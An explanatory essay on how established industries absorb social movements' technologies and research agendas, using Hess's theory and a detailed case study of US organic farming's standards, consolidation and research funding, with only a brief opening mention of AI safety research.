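# When industry absorbs a movement's research agenda: organic food, renewable energy and AI safety

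## What does it mean for an industry to absorb a movement's research?

Social movements sometimes develop technologies and related research that established industries at first ignore and later adopt. In the United States, for example, some of the activists who promoted wind and solar power hoped for self-reliant communities that would run their own affairs and energy systems. Wind power spread, but governments and companies came to run most renewable systems, largely on the model of the existing electricity industry. Brian Martin (2007), in a review titled *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, reported that those activists were disappointed.

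The sociologist David Hess, whose book of the same title Martin was reviewing, calls this process "incorporation and transformation". An established industry takes up products, practices, people or research that a movement developed (incorporation), then changes them to fit its existing products, methods and profits (transformation). Hess laid out this sequence in a 2005 article. He writes in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, an overview of this line of work, that the 2007 book introduced the phrase. *Undone Science* (2016) made the idea part of a general theory of movements that try to change how an industry works.

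Artificial intelligence now raises the same issue. AI safety research aims to prevent large-scale harm from the misuse, failure or unintended goals of advanced AI. It had early advocates outside the companies that build the most capable models, and those companies now employ people to do it. Going through Hess's sequence step by step helps show whether this resembles what happened to wind power.

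### The sequence

Absorption starts with a movement that promotes a technology or product. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess, 2005) uses the term in its title for campaigns by civil society organisations (groups that belong neither to the state nor to business) to promote an alternative technology or product and the policies that would support it. Hess argues that movements help to create technologies as well as opposing them or demanding access to them, and that the usual picture of activism leaves this out.

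Such movements generally include sympathetic firms, usually small at first, that make and sell the alternative. Hess calls this arrangement "private-sector symbiosis". The advocates find customers and lobby for favourable rules, and the firms show that the alternative can be made and that people will pay for it. In Hess's account, some of the movement's own members were in business from the beginning, well before any large corporation became involved. Enzo Ferrara (2008), in another review titled *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, points out that they mixed hopes for social change with hopes for profit. It would therefore be misleading to describe incorporation as the moment when money corrupts a pure cause.

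Ferrara describes industry as first ignoring or discouraging grassroots innovations, then at some point taking them up. A growing market is an obvious reason to change course. Philip Howard describes larger firms moving into organic food, a business with rapid growth and high margins. The large firms that enter need not be incumbents, the firms and agencies that already dominate the industry. When American utilities resisted rooftop solar panels, big finance and technology companies provided much of the money for the panels.

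Transformation gets its name from the next step, in which large firms take up the alternative and change its design to make it more compatible with their existing products and technological systems. They can do this without bad faith. A utility owns a grid, employs engineers who know how to run it, and has a way of billing people for using it. It can immediately use a wind turbine that feeds the grid, but it has almost no use for one designed to let a village do without the grid. Each design decision may be sensible engineering, but together they can remove the feature that the movement cared about most.

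By now several versions of the alternative are on the market, and people begin to fight over which should prevail. Hess calls these fights "object conflicts" or "design conflicts". The movement's organisations favour designs at one end of the range, and the established industry favours designs at the other. A later article by Hess, "What is a Clean Bus?", concerns such a dispute in city transit. The movement itself can also be divided. Introducing a book on organic food for the website Rorotoko, the sociologist Michael Haedicke describes a "transformative" vision of small farms, community businesses and egalitarian relationships, and a rival "expansionary" one. Haedicke presents this as a conflict between idealism and pragmatism, and notes that each camp claims the moral high ground.

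The evidence in the 2005 article comes from three cases: wind energy, open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and modify) and nutritional therapeutics (the treatment of illness through diet and supplements). The 2007 book is much broader, covering food and agriculture, energy, waste and manufacturing, infrastructure, and finance, though only in the United States. Hess calls the pattern a "tendency", which seems the right strength of claim. Large corporations moved into all three of the fields in the article, so these cases can show what incorporation looks like but not how often a movement's alternative disappears or survives in a niche that no large firm wants.

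### Undone science

People who promote an alternative technology soon need research, and often find that nobody has done it. Hess calls this gap "undone science", meaning research that would probably benefit the public but that institutions leave unfunded or unfinished. The idea is older than the theory of incorporation. Hess first set it out in detail in a 1998 conference paper, which was never published, according to the publication list *All Research*. The idea reached print in 2002, in an article Hess wrote with three co-authors, including Martin.

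Martin gives the example of nuclear power and car design, which attract heavy research funding, while energy efficiency receives little by comparison. Environmentalists who argue for energy efficiency therefore can't support it with as much authoritative research, so it looks weaker than it might be.

Hess, in *Undone science and social movements* (2015), classes undone science as a kind of ignorance called a known unknown, in which someone has already asked the question and can point to the missing answer. The term does not cover hazards that nobody has thought of yet. Residents face undone science when they want to know whether a factory's emissions are making them ill and discover that no one has taken measurements.

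Sources differ over why the gaps persist. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on citizens' part in assessing technology, lists cost and lack of profit among the reasons. Its example is rare diseases, which mainstream medical and pharmaceutical research long neglected until patient associations drew attention to them. Hess (2018), in *Social Movements and Energy Democracy*, makes the stronger claim that undone science arises when incumbents try to block research that would serve a movement's goals. The two explanations call for different evidence, because a funding gap can arise without anyone intending it, whereas blocking is a deliberate act that a historian should be able to document. Hess's 2016 definition, which Syed Raza quotes in *Science as Social Struggle*, falls between the two. It describes "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality"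 in funders' priorities.

This kind of gap can exist even where much research has been published. *Symposium: Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* points out that where research on a technology's risks is missing, there is often far more industry-funded research supporting its safety and effectiveness. Counting papers is therefore a poor way to tell whether a movement's questions have been answered.

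People call research "undone" when they lack it and think it would be worth having, but movements can be wrong about its worth. Hess applies the idea to campaigns for more research on complementary and alternative cancer treatments. Those studies might vindicate a treatment or show that it does nothing.

### Why a research agenda is different from a product

Hess's sequence describes products and technologies. A research agenda is a looser combination of questions, methods for answering them, people who can use those methods, and money to pay those people. An industry can take up any of these without the rest. Several features of research also make its absorption harder to see, and perhaps harder to undo, than that of wind turbines or organic vegetables.

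The clearest difference is in what happens to the people with the expertise. When a large company starts selling organic lettuce, small farmers still know how to grow it, even if the price falls. When a company hires a researcher away from an advocacy group or a university, that organization no longer has the researcher. The movement may gain an ally inside the company, but it loses someone who could have checked the company's work from outside. In a young field, where few people have the skills, a handful of such hires can move most of the available expertise into industry.

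A research question can change while keeping the same name. Suppose a movement asks whether a pesticide harms farm workers, and a manufacturer funds research on "pesticide safety" that measures residues on fruit. The second question is also worth studying, but a reader who sees only the heading might conclude that the first had been addressed. This is less likely to happen with products, because a buyer can usually take one apart or compare it with a rival. Judging whether a research programme has drifted from its original question requires someone who knows the field and can read the results, which is impossible if the company does not publish them.

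A firm that pays for a line of research can end it when budgets tighten or when the findings become awkward. If the movement has let its own funding lapse in the meantime, it may have no other way to continue the work.

Research also affects later disputes over design. Hess observes that it underlies disputes about regulation and helps shape the standards for future products. If the industry employs most of the people who can say which version of a technology is safe or clean, it enters those disputes with most of the evidence. Absorbing a research agenda therefore does more than absorbing a product, because it affects who can judge the products.

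Absorption is not in itself a bad outcome. Movements with undone science usually complain that nobody with money will pay attention to it, and absorption brings that attention. It can also come from outside industry. Hess uses "epistemic modernization" to mean the opening of science and regulation to the concerns of patients, users, social movements and others with little power. Hess sees this as a "countervailing (but not necessarily counterbalancing)" trend alongside industry's growing influence over universities. A public agency or university that takes up a movement's questions may also alter them, but it has no product of its own to protect.

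### Four goals, of which one is easiest to sell

Movements that try to change an industry usually have more than one aim. Hess sorts these aims into four types in the 2018 article, two about technology and two about society, with examples from energy.

Some movements want an alternative technology to grow, such as renewable power or energy efficiency. Others want to end an existing one, as in the campaigns against nuclear plants, uranium mining, hydraulic fracturing and the removal of mountaintops for coal. Others want to change who owns the industry and how it and its regulators make decisions. They back cooperatives, community wind farms and city-owned utilities, and in New York a coalition campaigned to open the state's energy reform programme to more public participation. (In place of this aim, the earlier scheme in the 2007 book had localism, the local provision of goods such as food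 and energy.) Still others want fair access, which in energy means affordable bills, no disconnections for customers who fall behind, and decent jobs. Hess treats these as ideal types, and real movements usually combine several.

An established company can meet a movement's wish for an alternative technology by adding a product line. It may resist for years first. Hess notes that American utilities opposed a rapid move to small-scale local power because they worried about profits and the stability of the grid. But once the alternative comes in a form that the company can own and sell, the company gives up little that it values by adopting it. The movement's other goals would require it to give up more. Ending a technology means writing off plants that still earn money. Changing ownership takes control away from the people who would have to approve the change, and fair access means serving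 customers who cannot pay the going rate. A company can therefore build hundreds of wind farms while keeping its coal plants, its shareholders and its disconnection policy.

This argument about incentives has exceptions. Governments can force companies to do what they would not choose. The movement against nuclear power had no product to offer, yet by Martin's summary it dramatically slowed the building of new plants, though it did not end the industry. Movements' goals can also conflict. Residents who fight a proposed wind farm are opposing a technology that other environmentalists want to expand, and Hess notes that incumbents sometimes ally with one kind of movement to undermine another, as when labour unions tied to the utilities oppose environmentalists and renewable energy firms.

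Hess describes movements that get their technology and little else as winning "partial victories". Martin, who has written with Hess and is a sympathetic reader, thinks despair would be a mistake, since movements do change the course of technology and leave later movements something to build on. Ferrara is warier and warns of "passive revolutions", in which an alternative establishes a market and the mainstream then absorbs it with no cultural change and little popular participation. Raza objects more fundamentally that Hess treats capitalism as background and so has no account of what a real transformation of society would involve. Much of this disagreement comes from what each writer compares the outcome with. More wind power is a gain compared with a world in which the movement never existed, but it looks meagre compared with self-governing communities or the socialist society that Raza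 would like Hess to have considered. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an argument that switches between them will not resolve the disagreement.

### Telling incorporation apart from its neighbours

Three other terms are often used in these discussions. Co-optation means that challengers gain a recognised place in an institution but not the changes they sought. Regulatory capture means that a public agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. "Washing", as in greenwashing, means that a company advertises a virtue it lacks or a change it has not made. Incorporation differs from washing because the company does adopt something, and from co-optation because the term leaves open whether the movement got what it wanted. A company may do several of these things in the same year.

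Because the word settles so little by itself, each case needs closer questions:

1. What did the industry take up?
2. What did it change?
3. Who now decides what counts?
4. What did it leave undone?

What an industry took up is usually the easiest to establish, from sales figures, job advertisements or lists of publications. Establishing what it changed requires an earlier version for comparison, and the best source is generally a description of the product or research that the movement wrote before the industry entered the field. The power to decide what counts as the product or research may belong to a government that defines a label, a trade body, scientists who referee one another's papers, or the company whose product is being judged. Who holds this power can matter more than any single design change, since the holder can keep making changes.

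The hardest question to answer is what the industry left undone, because nobody publishes a list of the studies they did not run. Movements also revise their aims over time. People who have spent ten years inside a company may come to believe that the part of the agenda it took up was the part that mattered, and only older documents will show whether they thought so at the start.

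## What happened to organic farming when large food companies took it up?

Organic farmers avoid most synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, and rely on compost, crop rotation and the natural enemies of pests. In the United States the practice grew out of the environmental movements of the 1960s and 1970s, and until the mid-1980s organic food was sold almost only in health food shops. In 2025 Americans bought $70.1 billion of organic food, 6.1% of the food market, according to *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026), a summary of the trade's own figures by the farm-advice organisation NCAT. The case is unusually well documented because "organic" has a legal meaning in the United States, and many of the drafts, votes and complaints that shaped it are public.

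### Farmers wrote the first rules

In 1973 a group of farmers founded California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF). More and more sellers were calling their produce organic, and shoppers could not tell which were honest. CCOF wrote a common standard, checked its members' farms against it and let those members use its label. Buck, Getz and Guthman (1996), in *Consolidating the Commodity Chain*, counted six agencies competing to certify California's farms by the mid-1990s.

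In this period, each of the six certifying agencies set its own standard, and most refused to disclose it. All six relied largely on fees from the growers they inspected, which gave them a reason to be lenient with members. A 1990 California law required growers to register with the state before using the word "organic", but it did not require inspections. In 1992, more than half of the registered growers had no certifier.

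Demand for organic food jumped in 1989, when shoppers became alarmed about Alar, a chemical that apple growers sprayed on their trees. By 1994, national sales of organic products had passed $2.3 billion, after growing by more than 20% a year. Companies that wanted to sell across the country faced differing state laws and private labels, and honest growers faced rivals who used the word "organic" loosely. Both stood to gain from a single national rule.

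Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990 and put the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in charge of it. Organic producers may use a synthetic substance only if it meets set criteria, the National Organic Standards Board recommends it, and USDA adds it to a National List (USDA, 2026). The board has 15 volunteer seats: four for farmers, two for handlers (companies that process or pack food), three for consumer advocates, three for environmentalists, and one each for a retailer, a scientist and a certifier (Organic Trade Association, *Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting Report*, 2026). The movement now had a place in government, but USDA, which mostly served conventional agriculture, made the final decisions.

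The certifiers disagreed about the national standard. Some saw themselves as grassroots organisations. They feared that agribusiness and chemical companies would press the federal government into adopting weaker criteria, and they wanted to remain free to set stricter requirements for their own members. Others wanted one standard for everybody, and one agency hoped to "take the religion out of certification".

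Haedicke's two visions of organic farming fit this quarrel. Haedicke explains on Rorotoko that people with the expansionary vision see organic farming as a set of techniques that do little environmental harm. For them, every additional organic acre is a gain, whoever farms it. People with the transformative vision could regard a bigger market as a loss if large farms supplied it. A uniform national standard is close to ideal for the first group but risky for the second. Haedicke stresses that the two sides often compromised, both in national regulation and in running individual shops, and thinks those compromises shaped the sector's long-term course.

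### California in 1995

While USDA and the board argued over how to carry out the law, Buck and colleagues studied what large companies were already doing. Between October and December 1995, they conducted more than 70 interviews in northern California with people at every stage of the organic vegetable trade, regulators and other experts.

Organic farms differed greatly in size and in what they grew. One 24-acre farm near San Francisco grew many crops, including purple Peruvian potatoes and unusual beets, and delivered them to an exclusive restaurant. At the other extreme, a company grew only carrots on 45,000 acres, 1,500 of them organic. Large growers moved their organic crops from place to place with the seasons, as conventional growers do, to supply shops all year. When large mechanised growers took up baby salad greens, many small farms could no longer make money from them.

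Buck and colleagues thought the most important trend was what they called "appropriation", in which a company takes over a job that farmers once did for themselves and sells it back to them as a product or service. Farmers who had made compost could now buy it, and specialist firms washed, packed and marketed the vegetables. Large companies preferred these stages and left much of the growing to smaller contractors, who bore the risk of pests and bad weather. Under this arrangement, a farm can stay small, independent and organic while other businesses keep most of the profit from its crop.

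The standards could favour companies with capital. A farmer had to follow organic rules on a piece of land for three years before selling its crops as organic. One conventional lettuce company avoided the wait by buying two tracts of land that were already certified.

Even so, Buck and colleagues concluded that most organic food still came from people whose practices and ideas ran against the trend in conventional farming. Small farms grew many crops at once and sold them at farmers' markets, by subscription or directly to restaurants. CCOF's members grew between six and ten crops on average, and a fifth of them grew more than 25. Large organic farms usually planted fewer crops at once but still rotated them. Nearly two thirds of California's organic growers had sales below $10,000 a year, and fewer than 1% had sales above $1 million. Workers on organic farms were less likely to be exposed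 to synthetic chemicals. Buck and colleagues were unsure whether organic farms treated workers better in other ways, partly because organic farmers resisted the subject.

The researchers chose northern California's vegetables because they were the fastest-growing part of the organic sector, which also made them a likely place for agribusiness to appear first. Their interviews are good evidence of how large companies entered organic farming, but weaker evidence of how much organic farming as a whole had changed.

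### The national rule and the buying of brands

USDA's first draft of the national rule, published in December 1997, would have allowed organic producers to irradiate food, spread sewage sludge on fields and grow genetically engineered crops. The public sent in 275,603 comments, most of them hostile. USDA gave way on all three points and issued a new proposal in 2000. The final rule took full effect in October 2002.

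This was a large victory over a federal department. Supporters of the transformative and expansionary visions could easily unite against irradiation, sludge and genetic engineering, because all three are things a producer does to food or puts on a field. They could oppose the draft without arguing about farm size, ownership or wages, on which they disagreed.

USDA settled the certifiers' dispute in favor of uniformity. Under the 2002 rule, a certifier may not require more than the federal standard from a farm that wants its organic seal. This gave shoppers a label that meant the same thing in every state, but the movement lost its usual way of raising standards, in which a certifier asked more of its members and attracted buyers through its reputation for strictness.

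Large companies bought organic brands quickly during these years. *Organic Processing Industry Structure (Updated 2016)* (Howard, 2016) places the first wave of acquisitions between the 1997 draft and the 2002 rule. That fits a common prediction that a national standard would bring consolidation, although such a fast-growing market would probably have attracted buyers anyway. In *Who Owns Organic?*, the Cornucopia Institute, a campaign group that monitors the organic trade, quotes Howard as saying in 2020 that nearly all of the 30 largest food processors in North America had acquired organic brands. The French company Danone had paid $12.5 billion for WhiteWave, and several companies that had refused offers for years had eventually sold.

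In 2005 the industry also got the law changed. Arthur Harvey, who grew organic blueberries in Maine, had sued USDA for permitting synthetic ingredients in processed organic food, and a federal appeals court agreed that the 1990 law did not allow them. The Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobby, asked Congress for help, and legislators allowed the ingredients by adding a provision to an agricultural spending bill.

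Critics often cite the rider as a plain case of weakened standards. It did weaken the 1990 law, by removing a limit that a farmer had just persuaded a court to enforce, but it changed little in practice because companies had already been using those ingredients under the 2002 rule.

### Has organic farming become conventional?

"Conventionalization" is the claim that organic farming comes to resemble the industrial farming it opposed. It covers changes in who processes and sells the food, how farms operate, and what farmers believe, and these changes need not happen together.

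The evidence for the claim is strongest beyond the farm, in processing and selling, where Howard found that consolidation among processors supported it. Factories gain more from size than farms do, and they face fewer biological obstacles such as seasons and pests.

Guthman followed the California study with a book, *Agrarian Dreams* (2004). According to *First major study of organic farming in California yields surprises*, UC Santa Cruz's summary of the book, corporate takeovers explained little of the growth in organic farming. Conventional growers converted to organic methods, did well and persuaded other experienced growers to follow. Many wanted higher prices for their crops. Others expected regulators to ban the pesticides they relied on, or worried about exposing themselves and other people to them. They brought their technical skills, buyers and ways of employing labour with them.

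This complicates the sequence in which large firms adopt an alternative and then redesign it. The typical organic farm could become more conventional even if no pioneer changed how they farmed, because the newcomers outnumbered the pioneers. Guthman noted, however, that price competition put pressure on every organic grower, including those who would have liked to farm less intensively.

Guthman also cautioned against nostalgia for small family farms, which were never the norm in California. Land there is expensive, and farmers have long had to get as much as they can from each acre. California's experience may therefore be a poor guide to places with a different history.

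In *Organic Agriculture and the Conventionalization Hypothesis* (2008), Henning Best tested the claim in one such place, using a 2004 survey of 973 organic farmers in three regions of West Germany to compare early and late converts. The newer farms were more specialised on average and slightly larger, and a few of them were very large. A growing share of farmers did not hold pro-environmental views, though most, new and old, still held them strongly. Steckley and Steckley (2026), in *Organic Carrots and Conventional Sticks*, reasonably include Best among the writers who see organic farms becoming more conventional, but Best found only the beginnings of such a change. Because the survey compared different farmers at one time, it can show that newcomers differed from pioneers, as in Guthman's account, but not that the pioneers changed.

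Other researchers have proposed that organic farming splits in two, with some farms becoming large and conventional while others stay small and keep to the early principles. Steckley and Steckley cite work from New Zealand and Ontario for this, and Buck and colleagues had already seen signs of the split in California. Studies in Texas and upstate New York gave mixed results.

Ika Darnhofer and colleagues objected in 2010 that much of this research measures the wrong thing. A large, specialised farm may look after its soil better than a small mixed one. They proposed judging farms by whether their practices follow organic principles. That standard seems right, but it makes conventionalization harder to test, because a census records acreage and not soil care. For now, conventionalization describes the organic food business well, California's vegetable farms fairly well and organic farms elsewhere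 only in part.

### Capture, dilution and the neglect of social aims

In *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (2010), Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard identified three processes: companies gain influence over the body that writes the standard (capture), the standard loosens so that more producers qualify (dilution), and the standard drops the movement's social aims. Later disputes provide examples of each, though some fit better than others.

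The Standards Board is the natural place to look for capture. According to the Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026), employees of Danone and Taylor Farms, a large salad company, hold the two handlers' seats. That proves little, because the board reserves those seats for handlers. But five of the 15 seats were empty: two of the farmers' four, two of the consumer advocates' three, and the certifier's. These vacancies raised the handlers' share of the sitting members from two in fifteen to two in ten and left only one consumer advocate. Political appointees at USDA and the White House clear the nominations in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the seats were left empty deliberately or through neglect.

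The depleted board did not simply do as companies asked. In May 2026 its ten members voted unanimously against adding chitosan, a substance that winemakers use to clarify wine, to the National List. USDA's treatment of the board's advice is better evidence of who holds power. In 2016, after a public campaign, the board voted to remove carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed, but USDA refused. The board was due to vote on carrageenan again in autumn 2026, and in *Action Alert*, Marchetti (2026) urged the Cornucopia Institute's supporters to keep campaigning.

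Cornucopia regards carrageenan as dangerous and complains that the industry conducted most of the studies that found it safe. A technical review for the board acknowledged some health concerns, including inflammation, but US regulators permit carrageenan in ordinary food. Regardless of whether carrageenan is safe, the dispute shows that the board's power is lopsided, because it can keep a new synthetic substance off the list by declining to recommend it but cannot make USDA remove one already listed.

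Hydroponics, in which growers feed plants with a nutrient solution instead of planting them in soil, is a good example of dilution. Food Consumer's *Industry Watchdog* (2016) reported a complaint by the Cornucopia Institute that USDA had quietly let more than 100 soil-less operations gain organic certification. This required no change to the standard, because certifiers read it generously and USDA let them. Many pioneers saw building healthy soil as the whole point of organic farming, while people with the expansionary vision would accept a greenhouse tomato as organic if it was grown without forbidden pesticides. In 2017 the board voted narrowly against recommending a ban.

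The US organic rule neglects the movement's social aims. Large companies had good reason to leave this gap alone, but they did not create it. IFOAM, the main international federation of organic organisations, includes "fair relationships and good quality of life for all involved" in its definition of organic agriculture, while the US rule sets no wages or working conditions beyond what other laws require. According to UC Santa Cruz, Guthman traced the gap to the early certifiers, whose standards growers designed and enforced for themselves. Many of those growers were employers.

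Large and small producers also sometimes take the same side. USDA spent more than a decade on a rule for the treatment of organic livestock and poultry, then withdrew it in 2018 without consulting the board. The Organic Trade Association, which had lobbied for the 2005 rider, sued to defend the board's role, and USDA later issued a revised rule. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict standard may want to keep it strict, because their higher prices depend on shoppers' trust and on keeping cheaper imitators out.

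### What the rules do for pesticides, soil and workers

Steckley and Steckley begin with two non-organic dairy farmers in Ontario. Nathan ploughs every year, uses plenty of commercial fertiliser and routinely sprays the common weedkiller glyphosate. Doreen rarely ploughs, plants cover crops after each harvest to protect the soil and grows lines of trees to reduce wind erosion. Doreen, who calls organic farming "a joke", also uses some glyphosate, so the farm cannot qualify as organic, and the dairy mixes its milk with Nathan's.

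The story illustrates the paper's main argument, that the principles of organic farming cover soil, wildlife, animals and people, but regulators mostly enforce a list of forbidden materials. According to the paper, no enforceable rule ensures soil conservation or biodiversity. That is a little too strong for the United States, where the national rule requires farmers to rotate crops and to maintain or improve their soil. But whether soil has improved is a matter of judgement, and an inspector can check much more easily whether a farmer has used a forbidden spray.

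The organic rules have their largest effect on pesticides, because they forbid most synthetic ones. Farmworkers probably benefit more than shoppers. Steckley and Steckley report that chemicals affect the people who work with them far more than the people who eat the food, especially in poorer countries that rely on manual labour. Many studies find that residues on conventional food are well below international safety limits. Organic food is not free of pesticides. ATTRA's *USDA Renews 56 Substances Listed for Organic Production* (2026) lists 24 synthetic substances among those that USDA renewed for organic crops and livestock. Organic rice growers can put copper sulfate in their paddies to kill algae and tadpole shrimp, and the National Organic Standards Board has been asking whether copper accumulates in the soil.

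The findings on soil are mixed. Some studies find more organic matter and microbial life in organically farmed soil. Others find that conventional farmers can get excellent results by ploughing less and planting cover crops, often with the help of herbicides. Organic farmers cannot use those herbicides, so they tend to control weeds by ploughing, which can add to greenhouse gas emissions. Findings on wildlife are also mixed, and can depend on whether scientists study a field or a whole landscape. Much of the disagreement comes from how studies categorise farms, since a comparison with farms like Nathan's will probably favour organic methods, while a comparison with farms like Doreen's may not.

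In the research that Steckley and Steckley review, pay and working conditions tend to be better on larger farms. This complicates the transformative vision, which associates small farms with fairness. There is some evidence that farmers and workers on organic farms are more satisfied with their lives, but low-income producers, many of whom cannot afford certification, tend not to receive its benefits.

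Steckley and Steckley would rather raise the minimum legal standards for all farms than improve the organic label. Guthman reached a similar view two decades earlier and suggested banning pesticides, subsidising sustainable farming and changing immigration policy to support farmworkers. Such measures would reach the large majority of farmland, which is not organic. But they would need legislators to defy conventional farmers, whereas CCOF needed only some willing growers and customers to start.

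### Four questions about organic farming

Large food companies took up the organic label and organic products more readily than organic farming. US sales of organic goods, including textiles and other non-food items, rose by 6.8% in 2025 to $76.6 billion, twice the growth rate of the comparable market, according to the Organic Trade Association's *A Data-Driven Look at the Organic Industry’s Next Growth Chapter* (2026). But Ingredients Network's *Organic food sales up in the US and UK* (2026) describes domestic production in both countries as stagnant, with imports making up the difference. The Swiss research institute FiBL (2026) reported that organic farmland worldwide was broadly stable in 2024 at 98.9 million hectares. More than half of that was in Australia, where most of it was grazing land. A single year is weak evidence, and higher prices alone can raise sales. Still, one argument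 for letting large companies in was that a growing market would put more land under organic management, and lately the market has grown without much new land.

Large food companies greatly changed how organic food got from farm to shop, but they changed its definition less than critics tend to suggest. Growers had already defined "organic" mainly by the materials a farmer could use. A large company could meet such a standard by replacing forbidden materials with permitted ones, while keeping its size, workforce and single crop.

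USDA decides what counts as organic, and it can reverse its decisions. In May 2025 it proposed to cancel a recently completed rule for organic pet food and mushrooms, again without consulting the board. A year later it had taken no further action, and producers still had to comply by March 2027. Crawford (2026), in *What's holding organic back?*, reports that organic producers also face growing competition from foods sold as "regenerative", a term with no federal definition. Shoppers who want to know what it means have roughly as little to go on as organic shoppers did when CCOF was founded in 1973.

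The organic rules do nothing about who owns the farms and brands, what farmworkers earn, or whether people on low incomes can afford the food. Organic farmers had also wanted public scientists to study their methods, which a label could not bring about.

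## What became of the research that organic farmers asked for?

The organic label helped shoppers, but it didn't help farmers control weeds without herbicides. Organic farmers wanted scientists to work on such problems, but for a long time few did. According to the USDA report *U.S. Organic Production, Markets, Consumers, and Policy, 2000–21* (Carlson, Greene and colleagues, 2023), the department funded few organic research projects before 2000.

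Organic farming relies on interactions between the parts of a farm. Clover leaves nitrogen in the soil for next year's corn, and a change of crop starves the pests that fed on the last one. Manure and dead plants feed soil organisms, which release nutrients as they break them down. Many agricultural experiments are too narrow to capture these interactions. For example, a researcher might vary the dose of fertiliser on one crop and weigh the harvest that autumn. To test a five-year rotation, a researcher has to grow every crop in it, preferably several times, and the work doesn't produce a product that a company could sell to farmers.

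USDA knew about the gap by 1980, when its own study team recommended research for organic farmers and for conventional farmers who might want to switch. The department appointed a full-time coordinator for organic farming, then abolished the post in 1982. That year the head of its in-house research agency, the Agricultural Research Service (ARS), told Congress that organic research received less than 0.2% of the agency's research budget. USDA abolished the post deliberately, but that alone does not show that chemical companies or anyone else had asked it to.

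### The Rodale trial

The Rodale Institute, a Pennsylvania non-profit that promotes organic farming, started its own experiment, the Farming Systems Trial, in 1981. The trial occupies 12 acres where farmers had grown corn conventionally every year for at least 25 years. Rodale Institute's *Economic Analysis for the Farming Systems Trial* describes three systems, each repeated eight times in randomised blocks so that a patch of good soil would not favour one of them.

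In the conventional system, Rodale Institute staff grow corn, soybeans, corn, corn and soybeans over five years, using the fertiliser and pesticides that Pennsylvania State University recommends. One organic system imitates a livestock farm, with a rotation of corn, soybeans, corn silage, wheat and hay, and receives aged cattle manure in the two corn years. The other gets its nitrogen from legumes instead of manure, in a three-year rotation of corn after hairy vetch, soybeans after rye, and then wheat. Neither organic system receives chemical fertilisers or pesticides. Towards the end of the third decade, the researchers added genetically modified crops and unploughed plots to keep up with changes in American farming.

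Rodale Institute's *The Farming Systems Trial* reports that organic yields were statistically comparable with conventional ones after a five-year transition. It also reports that soil organic matter rose to 4.5% in the ploughed manure plots and 3.9% in the ploughed legume plots, while in the conventional plots it rose from 3.3% to 3.6%. The length of the transition is itself a useful finding, because a typical three-year grant would have covered only the years in which organic farming looked worst.

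The yield result is easy to overinterpret because it compares individual harvests of a crop. Over 15 years, the conventional rotation includes nine corn crops and the legume rotation only five. A region that switched to the legume system would grow much less corn, even if each organic corn harvest were as large as a conventional one. It would grow wheat instead, which people may or may not want.

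The trial also compares whole packages of practices. The organic plots differ from the conventional ones in their crops, nutrient sources and lack of pesticides, so the results can't show which difference improved the soil. Organic farmers could fairly reply that they choose between packages too. But the trial has no plot that combines a long rotation and cover crops with occasional herbicide, as on the Ontario dairy farm whose owner called organic farming "a joke". It therefore can't show how much of the benefit a conventional farmer could get while still using some chemicals.

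Rodale Institute researchers chose corn and soybeans for their trial because those crops covered 49% of American cropland in 2007, while vegetables covered 1.5%. The trial is therefore relevant to much of American farmland but less so to the organic market, where fruit and vegetables have led sales for decades. The trial also uses a single field with one type of soil.

The institute that runs the trial says that a key objective was "to demonstrate" that organic farming could match conventional yields. That wording assumes the result. Randomised plots limit bias, but the institute still chose the conventional rotation and decides which results to publicise. The trial began as a study of how a farm converts to organic methods and gradually became a contest between organic and conventional farming, which suggests that a research question can change without any company's involvement.

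### Lipson counts the projects

By the mid-1990s organic farmers could complain that public scientists ignored them, but they had no good figures to support the complaint. Mark Lipson set out to get some for the Organic Farming Research Foundation (OFRF), a group Lipson had helped to found, which campaigns for research on organic farming. USDA had a database of about 30,000 summaries of research projects it supported, but no category in it for organic farming.

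*Searching for the "O-Word"* (Lipson 1997) reports a search for 71 keywords related to organic farming, which produced about 4,500 project summaries. Reviewers rated each one. To count as "Strong Organic", a project had to focus explicitly on organic systems or methods and take place in conditions like those on an organic farm. Only 34 qualified. Another 267 were rated "Weak Organic" because their topics were compatible with organic methods but the researchers had not placed the work in an organic context. The strong projects received $1.5 million in federal money in 1995, roughly 0.1% of USDA's research portfolio. Americans spent more than $3.5 billion on organic food in 1996.

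Lipson was an advocate, and the ratings involved judgement. But even counting every weak project as organic gives a total of only 301, or about 1% of the database. The weak projects may well have helped organic farmers, since a study of soil fungi, for example, can be useful on any farm. Lipson's stricter test still has a practical basis, because a method of weed control that works alongside synthetic fertiliser may fail without it, and an organic farmer needs to know that before trying it.

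The count gave campaigners a figure they could cite to Congress. UC Santa Cruz Library credits Lipson with getting several changes in agricultural funding through Congress, including a fivefold increase for organic research in 2008.

### Public money since 1997

A 1998 law made organic production and breeding a federal research priority. Most of the new money came later through the farm bill, the law that Congress rewrites about every five years to set farm and food policy. The 2002 farm bill launched the Organic Agriculture Research and Extension Initiative (OREI), which gives competitive grants for research and for teaching farmers about the results. It started at $3 million a year. The 2008 bill raised this to $20 million, although the programme received nothing in 2013, and the 2018 bill raised it in steps to $50 million a year from 2023. Carlson and colleagues report less progress inside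 USDA's own laboratories, where Agricultural Research Service spending on organic research rose from about $6 million in 2001 to $17 million in 2010, then fell to around $12 million.

Since then the farm bill has stalled. The 2018 law expired in 2023, and Congress has passed three one-year extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). The National Institute of Food and Agriculture's *Organic Agriculture Research and Extension Initiative* (OREI) offered $65 million for an expected 26 projects in a single notice covering the 2025 and 2026 budget years. Supporters of organic research had hoped for more, and Regeneration International's *The Organic Science and Research Investment Act* (2025) describes a bill that would raise OREI funding to $100 million a year by 2031. But the Senate committee's draft farm bill left out improvements to organic research,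 as Trometter complained on behalf of the Organic Farming Research Foundation in *Organic Week Was Full of Certified Smiles!* (October 2026).

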